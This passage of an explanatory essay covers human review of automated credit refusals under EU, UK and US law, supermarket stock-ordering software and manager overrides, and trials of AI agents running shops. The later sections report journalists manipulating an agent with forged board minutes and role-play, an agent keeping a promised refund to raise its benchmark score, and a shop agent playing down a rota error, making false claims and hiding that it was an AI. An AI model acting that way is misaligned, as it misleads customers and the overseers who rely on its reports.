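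A lender could respond by letting reviewers reverse only refusals. This would stop a prejudiced reviewer from turning down an applicant the software had approved, but it would not make the outcome fair. Jung's loan officers discriminated mostly by being generous to men, and similar reviewers would reverse refusals for more men than women.

### What European law gives a refused applicant

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The article allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. A lender that relies on a contract or on consent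 must still let applicants obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

The lender can therefore let software refuse an application and involve an employee only if the applicant asks. Article 22 often leads to review after the fact rather than prior approval.

Under guidance from the European data protection authorities, a lender cannot avoid the article by having an employee merely sign off on every refusal. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

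It was less clear what should happen when one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. In one case, a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a large German credit bureau, had scored her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

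In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled (case C-634/21) that producing a credit score can be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges reasoned that otherwise the credit bureau would owe applicants no explanation, because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one, because it did not know how the bureau had calculated the score.

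The judges did not say exactly how much reliance counts as strong. The German court that sent them the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. A lender that regularly approved people with poor scores after looking at other evidence could argue more convincingly that the score did not determine its decisions.

A second ruling, in February 2025 (C-203/22), concerned what the company must explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice held that the customer had a right to learn, in an understandable form, which procedure and principles the company had actually applied to their data. Handing over a mathematical formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result could be. A company that wants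 to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

An explanation of what would have changed a loan decision can help the applicant decide whether to ask for a review. A lender might tell Maria, for example, that it would have approved her loan if she had missed one fewer payment. If she has never missed a payment, she knows her file is wrong.

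### The AI Act from December 2027

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, overrule the system and stop it. Lenders must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

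These duties were due to apply to credit scoring in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it does not require a person to approve every loan. A lender could therefore refer borderline cases to a person and check a sample of the rest.

The article covers wrong predictions, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that it also makes overseers responsible for protecting fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination. An overseer can compare predicted defaults with real ones, but people may not agree on whether a set of refusals was fair. This makes it hard to prove that automation bias distorted an overseer's judgement. The paper suggests that expert testimony is the only workable way to prove it for now.

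The EU Policy Lab recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, and giving them clear guidelines on when to overrule an AI system. For example, a lender could show each loan officer how often they reversed refusals for men and for women with similar scores.

### British and American rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but relaxed Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, companies have been able to make significant decisions automatically on a much wider range of legal grounds, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Applicants still have the right to be given information about the decision, comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene.

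The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. This makes the quality of the human check part of the legal test, as in the European guidance. British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA ruling because it came after Britain left the EU, so it is less certain that a British credit bureau would be responsible for the decision.

United States federal law gives applicants no general right to have a person review a loan refusal, but it entitles them to the reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or say that the applicant can request them. Telling applicants only that their score was too low is not specific enough.

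If the refusal relied on a credit bureau's file, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the bureau. The applicant can then get a free copy of the file and dispute any errors, which the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. Correcting the file can do more lasting good than a review by one lender, because it also helps with later applications to other lenders. But a dispute doesn't help someone whose file is accurate but whose circumstances the model assessed incorrectly.

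### When the reviewer sees the same score

A right to human review can easily be of no use to the applicant. A reviewer who sees the same score and applies the same cut-off will reach the same decision, after a delay. If the reviewer uses their own judgement but has no new facts, some decisions will change, but the car-loan experiment gives little reason to expect better decisions. In both cases, the lender pays for the review and can cite it as evidence of fairness.

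The strongest argument for human review is that the applicant can supply information that both the software and the reviewer lack. Suppose a credit bureau has mixed up two people with the same name, and one man's file contains the other's unpaid debts. The model may work perfectly and still refuse him every time because its data is false. Or suppose a nurse has just moved from another country, where she repaid a mortgage on time for ten years. Her new credit file is accurate but almost empty. The model cannot use her old records, but a loan officer could read them.

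Applicants also choose whether to ask for a review, so reviewing on request can cost much less than reviewing every refusal. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applicants a year, 300 of them only because their files were wrong or misleading. Reviewing every refusal at $40 each would cost $400,000, or about $1,300 per mistake, even if reviewers caught all 300. If 600 applicants asked for a review, including 150 of the 300, the reviews would cost $24,000, or $160 per mistake if reviewers caught all 150.

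The other 150 would get no help. Some would not know about the right to review, and others would assume the computer was correct. Confident and well-educated people may be more likely to complain, whether or not they have a good case. Specific reasons for refusal make the right more useful because they help people recognise when a decision was based on bad data.

For the review to work, the lender has to give the reviewer the model's score and the reasons behind it, the application, the applicant's reply, and the authority to change the result. If the file is wrong, the reviewer can often correct the data and run the model again, which leaves less room for personal preference than deciding the case from scratch would. An unusual case such as the nurse's needs judgement, and the reviewer should record what new evidence justified the loan.

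None of the lending experiments described above tested reviews that applicants had requested, so the case for the right rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Lenders could supply part of the missing evidence by tracking the loans they approve on review. If the model had estimated a 16% risk of default for these borrowers and only 6% defaulted, the reviewers would be finding something it had missed. If about 16% defaulted, they would probably be adding little to the model's estimate.

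## Automatic stock ordering and the people who override it

Software calculates most of the daily orders at a large supermarket, which sells tens of thousands of products. A shop manager can check the shelves, whereas a loan officer who reviews a refusal often has no more information than the software. Managers can often change an order before the shop sends it, so stock control offers good evidence on whether people improve the software's decisions. A single mistake usually leads only to a lost sale or a few cartons of sour milk.

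### How the software sets an order

Each time a cashier scans a carton of milk, the shop's stock record falls by one, and each delivery raises it again. The software uses past sales to forecast how much the shop will sell before it can restock, then adds some extra, called safety stock, in case demand is higher than expected. The total is the target level, and the software orders the difference between that and what the shop already has.

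The usual formula is

*target = mean demand over the cover period + safety factor × standard deviation over that period*

The cover period is the time an order has to last, including the wait for delivery. The standard deviation measures how much demand varies around its mean. Suppose a shop sells an average of 10 cartons a day with a standard deviation of 4, and the cover period is four days. Mean demand over the period is 40 cartons. If each day's sales are independent, busy and quiet days partly cancel out, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days and is 8 over the period rather than 16. With a safety factor of 1.65, the target is 40 + 1.65 × 8 = 53.2, or about 53 cartons. If the shop has 18 cartons and another 20 are on their way, the software orders 15.

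The safety factor depends on how costly it is to run out compared with having stock left over. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio called the critical fractile, which is the profit on one sale divided by the sum of that profit and the cost of holding one leftover unit. In simple cases, the ratio equals the ideal probability of having enough stock. The table applies it to the milk, assuming demand follows a bell curve.

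| Profit on a sale, compared with the cost of a leftover carton | Chance of having enough | Safety factor | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 0 | 40 |
| 4 times as much | 80% | 0.84 | about 47 |
| 19 times as much | 95% | 1.65 | about 53 |

Somebody at the retailer has to estimate these costs. If they underestimate the cost of waste, the software will order too much milk every day, even if its calculations are correct.

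Baek and colleagues' version of the formula also caps the size of each order, mainly to keep stock levels from swinging. A cap can limit the damage from a typing mistake or a wildly wrong forecast too. Retail software without such limits has caused expensive accidents. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe in *Believing in Analytics* how automatic pricing put thousands of products on sale for £0.01 and cost small sellers up to £100,000. A minimum price would have prevented most of that loss.

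### When the stock record is wrong

The software calculates orders from the stock record, which can differ from what is on the shelf. Items get stolen or broken, and a cashier may scan one pot of strawberry yoghurt four times when the customer is buying four different flavours.

A wrong stock record can stop orders. Some systems order only when the record falls to a set level, the reorder point. Suppose the reorder point for saffron is 4 jars. The record shows 6, but somebody has stolen the last jars and the shelf is empty. Nobody can buy saffron, so the record stays at 6 and the software never orders more. The lack of sales may also lower the forecast, as if customers had lost interest.

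The harm from a wrong stock record is harder to notice in a system that tops up to a target every day. If the milk record is 6 cartons too high, the software tops the shop up to 47 cartons instead of 53. The shop still has milk on most days, but the chance of running out during the cover period rises from 5% to about 18%. If the record is 6 cartons too low, the shop keeps 6 cartons too many, and some may go off.

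Errors in stock records are very common. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 records from 37 shops belonging to one retailer and found that 65% were wrong. Differences between shops accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the errors, and differences between product categories for 26.4%. So the retailer could not have solved the problem by replacing the managers of a few badly run shops, though its auditing practices did help to reduce the errors.

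Later research suggests that correcting stock records raises sales. RGIS, a company that sells stock counts, describes a study of about 100 shops and one million product records. Some shops counted their stock and corrected the records, while others carried on as usual. About 60% of the records were wrong. Those that were too high were off by 6.6 units on average, and those that were too low by 6.0. Correcting wrong records increased sales by 4–8%. If that increase applies only to the products with wrong records, and those products sell about as well as the rest, a shop's total sales would rise by 2.4–4.8%. RGIS benefits from such findings, but the comparison with shops that did not count their stock makes them more convincing than a before-and-after figure.

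Another recent study looked for the causes of these errors in roughly 24,000 products at 11 shops of a British grocery chain. *The Sales You're Losing to an Inventory Record*, a Supply Chain Now trade article about the study, points out that almost none of the forecasting and ordering software that retailers buy checks whether the stock figure is correct.

Counting takes time, so it matters which products staff count. Suppose a count takes 30 seconds and costs 10p in wages, and one record in 100 has frozen as the saffron record did. If saffron sells one jar every two days at a profit of £2, an empty shelf loses £1 a day. Finding the frozen record 30 days sooner saves £30, but only one count in 100 finds one, so the average saving is 30p per count. For a product that sells one jar a month at the same profit, the average saving is 2p, which is less than the 10p in wages.

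Software can help choose what to count by looking for products that have stopped selling. If customers buy saffron at random times, at an average of one jar every two days, the chance of ten days without a sale is below 1%. A record that shows stock but no sales for ten days is therefore worth checking. The test works badly for a product that sells once a month, because ten days without a sale is normal.

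Many shops also send staff round the aisles to look for empty shelves. ECR Group, a retail research body, notes that most shops spend almost 10% of their sales on labour, so cutting these rounds could noticeably raise profits if the records stayed accurate. Robots that photograph the shelves can do some of this work. Walmart tried them in about 500 shops but ended the project in 2020. A photograph can show that the saffron has run out, but it may not show how many jars are behind the front row or in the stockroom, so robots are better at finding empty shelves than at correcting every record.

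### Managers who ordered early

Even with correct records, managers may have good reasons to change an order. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) compared the software's recommendations with the orders managers placed at five shops of a supermarket chain. The data covered 19,417 combinations of product and shop.

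The managers consistently moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones. For example, if the software scheduled 100 cases for Thursday and 300 for Saturday, a manager might move 100 of the Saturday cases to Thursday so that staff had 200 to unpack on each day. The changes depended partly on how large a supplier's case was compared with daily sales and how much shelf space the product had.

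The software was minimising a list of costs that left out the cost of unpacking goods and the extra sales that fuller shelves could bring. The managers seem to have allowed for both, so their changes probably improved on the software's plan, even though they had not found a mistake in the forecast.

The researchers then used the managers' past changes to build a method for adjusting the software's recommendations automatically. It spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock. When managers keep making the same sensible change, a retailer can therefore build it into the software so they don't have to make it themselves. The researchers studied only one chain and judged the method by workload and stock rather than profit.

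### Merchants who kept slow-selling car parts

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that overrides reduced profit on balance at an American retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software recommended removing slow-selling parts from particular shops, and its merchants, the employees who choose which products to stock, could decide to keep them.

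The experiment covered 4,397 products. For each one, the retailer followed the software's recommendation in a randomly chosen 15% of the shops and the merchants' decision in the rest. Because the shops were chosen at random, the difference in profit is good evidence of the overrides' effect. On average, the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

The merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. This makes sense, because the software has little sales history for a new part, while a merchant might know that a popular car is about to reach the age at which its alternator tends to fail. For a part that has sold for ten years, the sales record already contains most of what the merchant knows, and the merchant may be reluctant to drop the part.

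The retailer could therefore gain by letting merchants overrule the software only on growing products. The average result alone would have suggested abolishing all overrides, including the useful ones. The experiment concerned whether to stock a product at all, so it is weaker evidence about changes to order size.

### When local knowledge wins

Large changes to an automatic order may be more useful than small ones. Baek and colleagues cite research by Fildes and others on forecasts at four companies, where small human adjustments tended to make forecasts less accurate and large ones tended to improve them. A manager who triples an order usually has a reason, such as a street festival outside the shop, while one who adds three cartons may only feel that the number looks low.

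People also make predictable mistakes when they choose quantities themselves. Sachs and colleagues review laboratory experiments that found "demand chasing", in which people order more after a busy day and less after a quiet one. If a shop sells an average of 10 cartons a day and happens to sell 17 on Monday, its expected sales for Tuesday are still 10, so a manager who orders seven extra cartons is reacting to chance. Other participants in the experiments kept their orders too close to a familiar starting figure, a habit known as anchoring.

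A manager is therefore most likely to improve an order when they know something specific that has not yet affected sales, such as a road closure next week or a rival shop that has just shut. A retailer could ask managers to enter a reason for each change. The few seconds this takes would discourage small adjustments but would hardly deter someone who needs 200 extra bottles of water for a festival. If a reason includes information the software could use, such as school holiday dates, the retailer can add it to the forecast.

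Managers' incentives also affect how much they order. A manager whose bonus depends on full shelves, but who does not pay for waste, will tend to order too much, like the underwriters who took on too much risk when they competed for car loans.

It is hard to check afterwards whether an override helped, because unsold stock appears in the accounts but sales lost when a manager orders too little do not. A retailer that judged overrides only by waste would favour managers who cut orders. It could compare them more fairly by ignoring a small random share of the overrides, as the car parts retailer did, and recording how often each group of shops ran out.

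### Marks and Spencer without its ordering system

In April 2025, the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) had to order much of its stock by hand. Criminals had entered its computer systems on 17 April by impersonating someone. M&S discovered them two days later and shut down many systems to stop the attack from spreading. Its executives told MPs that more than half of its systems were unaffected even at the height of the attack (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025).

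The shops stayed open, but employees had to forecast demand, place orders and allocate stock manually. Butler and Milmo (2025), in *Hack fallout Every day costs chain millions in lost sales*, reported that shops were struggling to keep their shelves full and that staff had at one point checked fridge temperatures by hand. Greencore, which makes food for M&S, also went back to pen and paper. Without the usual detailed forecasts, it sent more food than it had sent at Christmas so that shops had everything they needed "and some more", its boss said in the BBC's *M&S supplier resorts to pen and paper after cyber attack*.

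The formula shows why poor forecasts lead to so much extra stock. Suppose the staff ordering milk are twice as uncertain about demand as the software was, so the standard deviation over four days is 16 cartons instead of 8. To keep a 95% chance of having enough, they have to raise the target from 53 cartons to 66. Mean demand is still 40, so most of the 13 extra cartons will be left over.

M&S's *Half Year Results For The 26 Weeks Ended 27 September 2025* (2025) fit this explanation. Food sales rose 7.8%, but the operating margin (profit as a share of sales) fell from 5.1% to 2.0%. M&S blamed the fall largely on food it had to throw away or discount because staff were allocating stock by hand. Its food business made a profit of £89.1 million, which implies sales of about £4.5 billion at a 2.0% margin. At the old margin, it would have made roughly £140 million more.

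Manual ordering probably accounts for somewhat less than that, since M&S also faced higher taxes and a new packaging charge that year. M&S had also chosen to risk waste to keep shelves full and protect its suppliers. But waste fell again once the systems were working, which supports the company's explanation.

The clothing and home business did worse, mostly because M&S could not take orders on its website for about six weeks. Its online sales fell by 42.9%, while sales in shops fell by only 3.4%. The much larger figure that the company gave MPs, an estimated £300 million of lost profit before insurance, is therefore a poor measure of the cost of ordering stock by hand. The group's adjusted profit for the full year fell to £671.4 million, from £881.1 million the year before, according to M&S (2026).

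The M&S outage is evidence of what happens when a company has little practice in working without its software. Archie Norman, the chairman, told MPs that shop employees had to work in ways they had not used for 30 years. The outage does not show that software orders food better than people do, because the staff had to learn the work during an emergency, without the ordering program or much of the data it used.

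Norman also said M&S did not have a complete second system ready because retailers cannot afford one. A bank that handles people's wages must not fail, he said, so it pays for several layers of backup and perhaps three times the computing capacity it needs. M&S's chief lawyer, Nick Folland, advised other businesses to make sure they could run on pen and paper.

A cheap way to follow that advice would be for each shop to keep a weekly printout of its target stock levels. If the computers failed, an employee who counted 18 cartons of milk against a target of 53 could order 35, minus any already on their way. The list would become less accurate as the weather and promotions changed, but still far better than guessing. Staff would need to practise using it, and the warehouse would have to be able to accept orders by telephone or on paper.

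The Co-op, another British grocer, also took systems offline during an attack that spring. M&S had been left with surplus food, but the Co-op had shortages, which were worst in rural shops, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Cyberattacks on UK retailers highlight data and cybersecurity risks*. A retailer short of stock might reasonably supply a village's only food shop first, because customers there have fewer alternatives than those in a city.

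### What Walmart and Amazon claim

Large retailers have started to add newer kinds of AI to stock control, but much of the public information comes from their own announcements. Walmart said in 2025 that software it calls "self-healing inventory" was sending surplus goods to places that needed them. Amazon announced an AI agent for independent businesses on its website that monitors their stock, warns them about slow-selling goods and can act on its own advice if the seller permits it. Amazon also claimed that a new forecasting model had improved its regional forecasts for millions of popular products by 20%.

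Even if that figure is right, the better forecast may cut the target stock by only about 5%. If "20% better" means that the standard deviation in the milk example is 20% smaller, the safety stock falls from 13.2 cartons to 10.6, and the target from about 53 to 51. Saving two cartons per shop is still worthwhile for a company of Amazon's size. To judge such systems, outsiders would need figures for waste and empty shelves with and without them, ideally from shops chosen at random.

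### Testing language models on stock orders

Baek and colleagues ran a more open test of whether a language model can order stock. They simulated 1,320 cases, each involving one product. They invented the demand pattern for 720 cases and used real sales of 200 products from the clothing chain H&M for the other 600. In a third of the cases, deliveries arrived immediately, and in another third they took four periods. In the rest, each order was equally likely to take one, two or three periods or never arrive.

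The researchers compared the standard formula with a language model and with two combinations of them. In one, the formula recommended an order and the model made the decision. In the other, the model estimated demand and the formula calculated the order. The scores below are for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A score of 100% would mean selling every item customers wanted and having none left over, which no method could achieve in practice.

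| Method | All cases | Invented demand, reliable deliveries | H&M demand, reliable deliveries | Unreliable deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 44.5% | 67.7% | 48.6% | 15.4% |
| Model alone | 49.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 35.3% |
| Formula recommends, model decides | 53.8% | 68.9% | 52.5% | 38.5% |
| Model forecasts, formula decides | 50.1% | 70.9% | 53.7% | 21.8% |

Giving the model the formula's recommendation and letting it make the decision produced the best overall score, 21% above the formula alone. Most of that advantage came from cases in which a quarter of orders never arrived. Where deliveries were reliable, the advantage was only about 4%.

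The formula did badly when orders were lost because it subtracts goods on their way from the next order and could not detect that some would never arrive. The language model could work out that an order was lost and replace it. A retailer could get part of the same benefit without a language model by using a simple rule that alerts someone when a delivery is overdue.

With reliable deliveries, the best method was to let the model forecast demand and the formula calculate the order. The model could draw on general knowledge, such as that people buy swimwear in summer, and was good at detecting steady changes. When demand was rising, this combination scored 79.1%, compared with 62.6% for the formula. When demand varied randomly around a constant average, the formula alone scored 80.2% and the model alone only 65.3%. This was partly because the model treated random variation as a pattern, much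 as human managers do when they chase demand.

The model also adjusted poorly to the cost of leftovers. It ended 73.6% of periods with stock left over when running out and overstocking were equally costly, and 76.4% when running out was 19 times as costly. The formula's figure rose from 47.0% to 59.7%. A model that overstocks regardless of the cost would be a poor choice for ordering fresh fish. An AI agent in charge of a shop can also over-order.

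There are reasons to be cautious about all of these scores. The researchers counted every overall loss as zero, so a method that occasionally lost a lot of money would look no worse than one that broke even. They also assumed that the stock record was correct and that the shop knew how much customers had wanted even after it ran out, though real shops often know neither. On the other hand, the three models they tested were fast, relatively cheap ones from 2025, and newer models may do better.

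### Who should have the final say

The same researchers tested whether people could improve on these methods in a classroom experiment with 69 participants, who played up to three ordering games. In the first, they saw the formula's recommendation and placed the order themselves. In the second, they also saw the language model's recommendation and its reasons. In the third, the model placed the orders, and participants could give it written guidance every four periods.

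| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 37.6% |
| Formula and person, who decides | 46.6% |
| Formula and model, which decides | 48.2% |
| Formula and model, which decides with a person's guidance | 46.4% |
| Formula, model and person, who decides | 53.4% |

People who made the final ordering decision scored higher than the automatic method advising them, by 9 percentage points when it was the formula alone and by about 5 when it was the formula and model together. They were especially useful when the model did not detect that an order had been lost. Giving the model only occasional guidance did not improve its score. A person who can intervene only every fourth period may be too late, because an order placed three periods ago is hard to take back.

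The researchers compared the spread of scores with and without the model's help, to rule out the possibility that the average rose only because weak players copied the model and strong ones ignored it. They estimated that at least 30–60% of participants, depending on the game, did better with the model than either they or the model would have done alone.

This is encouraging evidence for prior approval, but the participants considered only one product at a time. A manager who spent ten seconds on each of 20,000 products would need more than 55 hours to approve one day's orders, so the retailer has to choose which orders to show the manager. Orders for products that have overdue deliveries or have unexpectedly stopped selling are good candidates, because a phone call or a look at the shelf can provide information the software lacks.

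## AI agents put in charge of a shop

In the stock-ordering simulations, a language model only had to choose the size of the next order. Since 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, have let agents run whole shops. The agents choose stock, set prices, deal with customers and, in the latest trials, manage human employees. They have made many mistakes, most of which cost little money, and both companies have published a good number of them.

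### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a report from June 2025, describes the first trial. For about a month, a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent that staff nicknamed Claudius ran a shop consisting of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad checkout in the company's San Francisco office. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

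The agent could search the web, change prices at the checkout and chat on Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could also keep notes, which it needed because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Andon's staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee when the agent emailed them. They also acted as its wholesalers, without telling the agent.

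The agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, but it was bad at making money. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold for $15 online, but the agent only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold cans of Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

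Customers also talked the agent into discounts. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. Such a discount would turn a 60-cent profit into a 15-cent loss on a drink that cost the shop $2.40 and sold for $3. When an employee questioned the policy, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The largest loss came from tungsten cubes, which employees began ordering as a joke. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, then sold them for less than it had paid. A checkout program that blocked sales below cost would have prevented this loss, however persuasive the customers were.

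On 31 March 2025 the agent described a conversation with an Andon employee who did not exist. The next morning it said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal later that day. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent, but thought better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) was harsher about the company's own agents, reporting that none had made a meaningful profit even though staff regularly intervened.

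### Better tools and an AI manager

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the months that followed. Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also let the agent see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and send payment links so that customers could pay before the agent ordered anything. Anthropic did not let the agent pay suppliers. This restriction, enforced outside the agent, meant that a person had to check and approve every purchase first.

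Anthropic also required the agent to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them for a new product. Its prices rose and its promised delivery times grew longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this requirement among the most effective changes. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic also put a second agent in charge of the first, with less success. It named this "CEO" Seymour Cash and had it set sales targets and approve financial decisions. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

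The number of discounts fell by about 80% under the new manager, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the shop might have gained little. To take invented figures, suppose it had been giving 100 discounts of $1 and 10 refunds of $3, at a total cost of $130. Giving 20 discounts and 30 refunds instead would cost $110, which is only 15% less.

Anthropic thinks the manager failed partly because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had the same blind spots. When an employee proposed fixing a price for onions to be delivered months later, both agents responded enthusiastically. Another employee had to tell them that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. The three people who approved Citibank's Revlon payment similarly shared a misunderstanding.

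People stepped in on other occasions too. When an employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered that employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone. Another employee persuaded it that colleagues had elected a man named Mihir as chief executive, and the trial's organisers had to restore the AI manager to its post.

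It is hard to tell which change made the shop profitable, because Anthropic introduced new models, tools, procedures and instructions over the same months, while its employees grew tired of pressing the agent for bargains.

### Journalists who emptied the machine

In November 2025 Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try the agent for three weeks. Joanna Stern, the reporter who looked after it, described the results in an article that To Vima republished. The machine was a cabinet with a fridge attached. It had no locks or sensors, so Stern had to receive the goods, stock the shelves and record what was there.

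The first version used the older Sonnet 3.7 model. It refused bad deals while only a few people could talk to it, but became easier to persuade after nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a day of free goods. Another invented a company rule about revealing people's identities, accused it of breaking the rule and demanded that it stop charging for goods, so it cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. It was soon more than $1,000 in debt, though the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

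Anthropic then installed the newer model with its AI manager, which ended the giveaway and at first refused further price cuts. But a journalist produced a fake company document and minutes of an imaginary board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the manager's powers and stopped all sales for profit. The manager discussed this with the shopkeeper and accepted it, and everything became free again.

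Anthropic and Andon suggested that the agent may have lost track of its goals as its context window filled up. The model also had fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic sells. But a better memory would not have helped the agent tell whether the minutes were real. If the agent had been unable to change its manager's powers without Andon's staff, they could have checked the minutes with one telephone call.

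The newsroom was a much harsher test than an ordinary shop would be, because the journalists were trying to break the system and had little to lose. But an online shop may have thousands of visitors, and one successful trick can spread among them quickly.

### A year of simulated sales

Andon had tested AI shopkeeping in a simulation, Vending-Bench, before it used a real fridge. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep a vending machine in place. It emails suppliers, orders goods, sets prices and collects the takings, while a program calculates how many items customers buy. In the first published results, from early 2025, the best model ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried the task.

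Some runs went very badly, which the average did not show. In one, the agent wrongly concluded that its business had closed, then reported the daily $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. For an owner with only one shop, the average understates the risk of using an agent that usually does well but occasionally fails badly.

The successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged about $5,500 in late 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026. Newer models have appeared since then, so these scores are not the limit of what agents can do.

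A higher score does not necessarily mean better conduct. In one run, Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, which raised its score slightly. The simulated customer could not tell other shoppers, leave a bad review or sue. The simulation also leaves out employees, theft and colleagues with forged documents, so it would not have predicted much of what happened in the newsroom.

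### A boutique in San Francisco

Andon Market, which opened on 10 April 2026, is a much larger trial. Andon signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a payment card and the goal of making a profit. Luna found decorators, chose the stock and interviewed job applicants, but did not always tell them that it was an AI. It hired two clerks at $22 to $24 an hour without health insurance, according to the Spider's Web article *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting in Polish.

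The agent kept ordering candles in many sizes and scents. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reported that visitors also found mushroom books and playing cards, but no price tags. Customers had to pick up a telephone and ask the agent for the price. When a reporter from NBC News (2026) tried to buy a candle, the agent asked which one, but the candle had no label. The agent also bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale in the shop.

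The agent also made mistakes with the staff rota, at one point scheduling nobody for three days. Axel Backlund, one of Andon's founders, told ABC7 New York in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* that the agent then wrote messages playing down the error. Three days' rent comes to about $750, and the shop also lost whatever sales it would have made.

Some of the agent's statements were false. In a telephone interview with NBC, it explained why it had chosen a particular brand of tea for the shop, although the shop doesn't sell tea. Moneywise reports that it emailed a correction minutes later. The prompt correction is mildly encouraging, but it might not have reached a customer who had already set off to buy the tea.

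The agent's description of its own supervision may therefore be unreliable. It told Sherwood News that an Andon employee approved "certain things" and that it sought a board's permission for large purchases and changes to opening hours or policy. If that is accurate, expensive decisions need approval in advance, while the agent handles cheaper purchases such as candles.

### Late for 17 of 23 shifts

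In August 2026 Andon reported that the agent had dismissed an employee, and several newspapers described it as the first dismissal of a person by an AI. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) gives a less dramatic account. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent had given warnings and arranged training for months but had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Andon's staff told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. It then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon reviewed and carried out.

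The agent's handbook required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, and dismissal for further lateness. But the agent had recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder. At the rate of 17 in 23 shifts, the third late arrival would come around the fourth shift. A spreadsheet that counted clock-in times could have alerted Andon months earlier, and would have applied the same rule to every employee.

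The employee had also bought snacks with the company card after the agent withdrew its permission, and had left the shop unattended. The dismissal may therefore have been reasonable, but Andon thought the agent was a bit quick to replace the employee. Barmann (2026) recounts in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the agent recommended an applicant who seemed underqualified and had missed the first interview.

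Andon's review was not very independent, because its staff had raised the question of dismissal first. An agent that tends to agree with people may have taken the question as a hint. A better test would have been to give several copies of the agent the same attendance records, word the question differently for each, and count how many recommended dismissal.

Lukas Petersson, Andon's other founder, said a human manager would probably have acted much sooner. He also worries that developers are training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly. Andon plans to replace the shop's model as new ones appear, so an agent that is too lenient this year might be too harsh next year, even if nobody changes the handbook.

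### What happened to the $100,000

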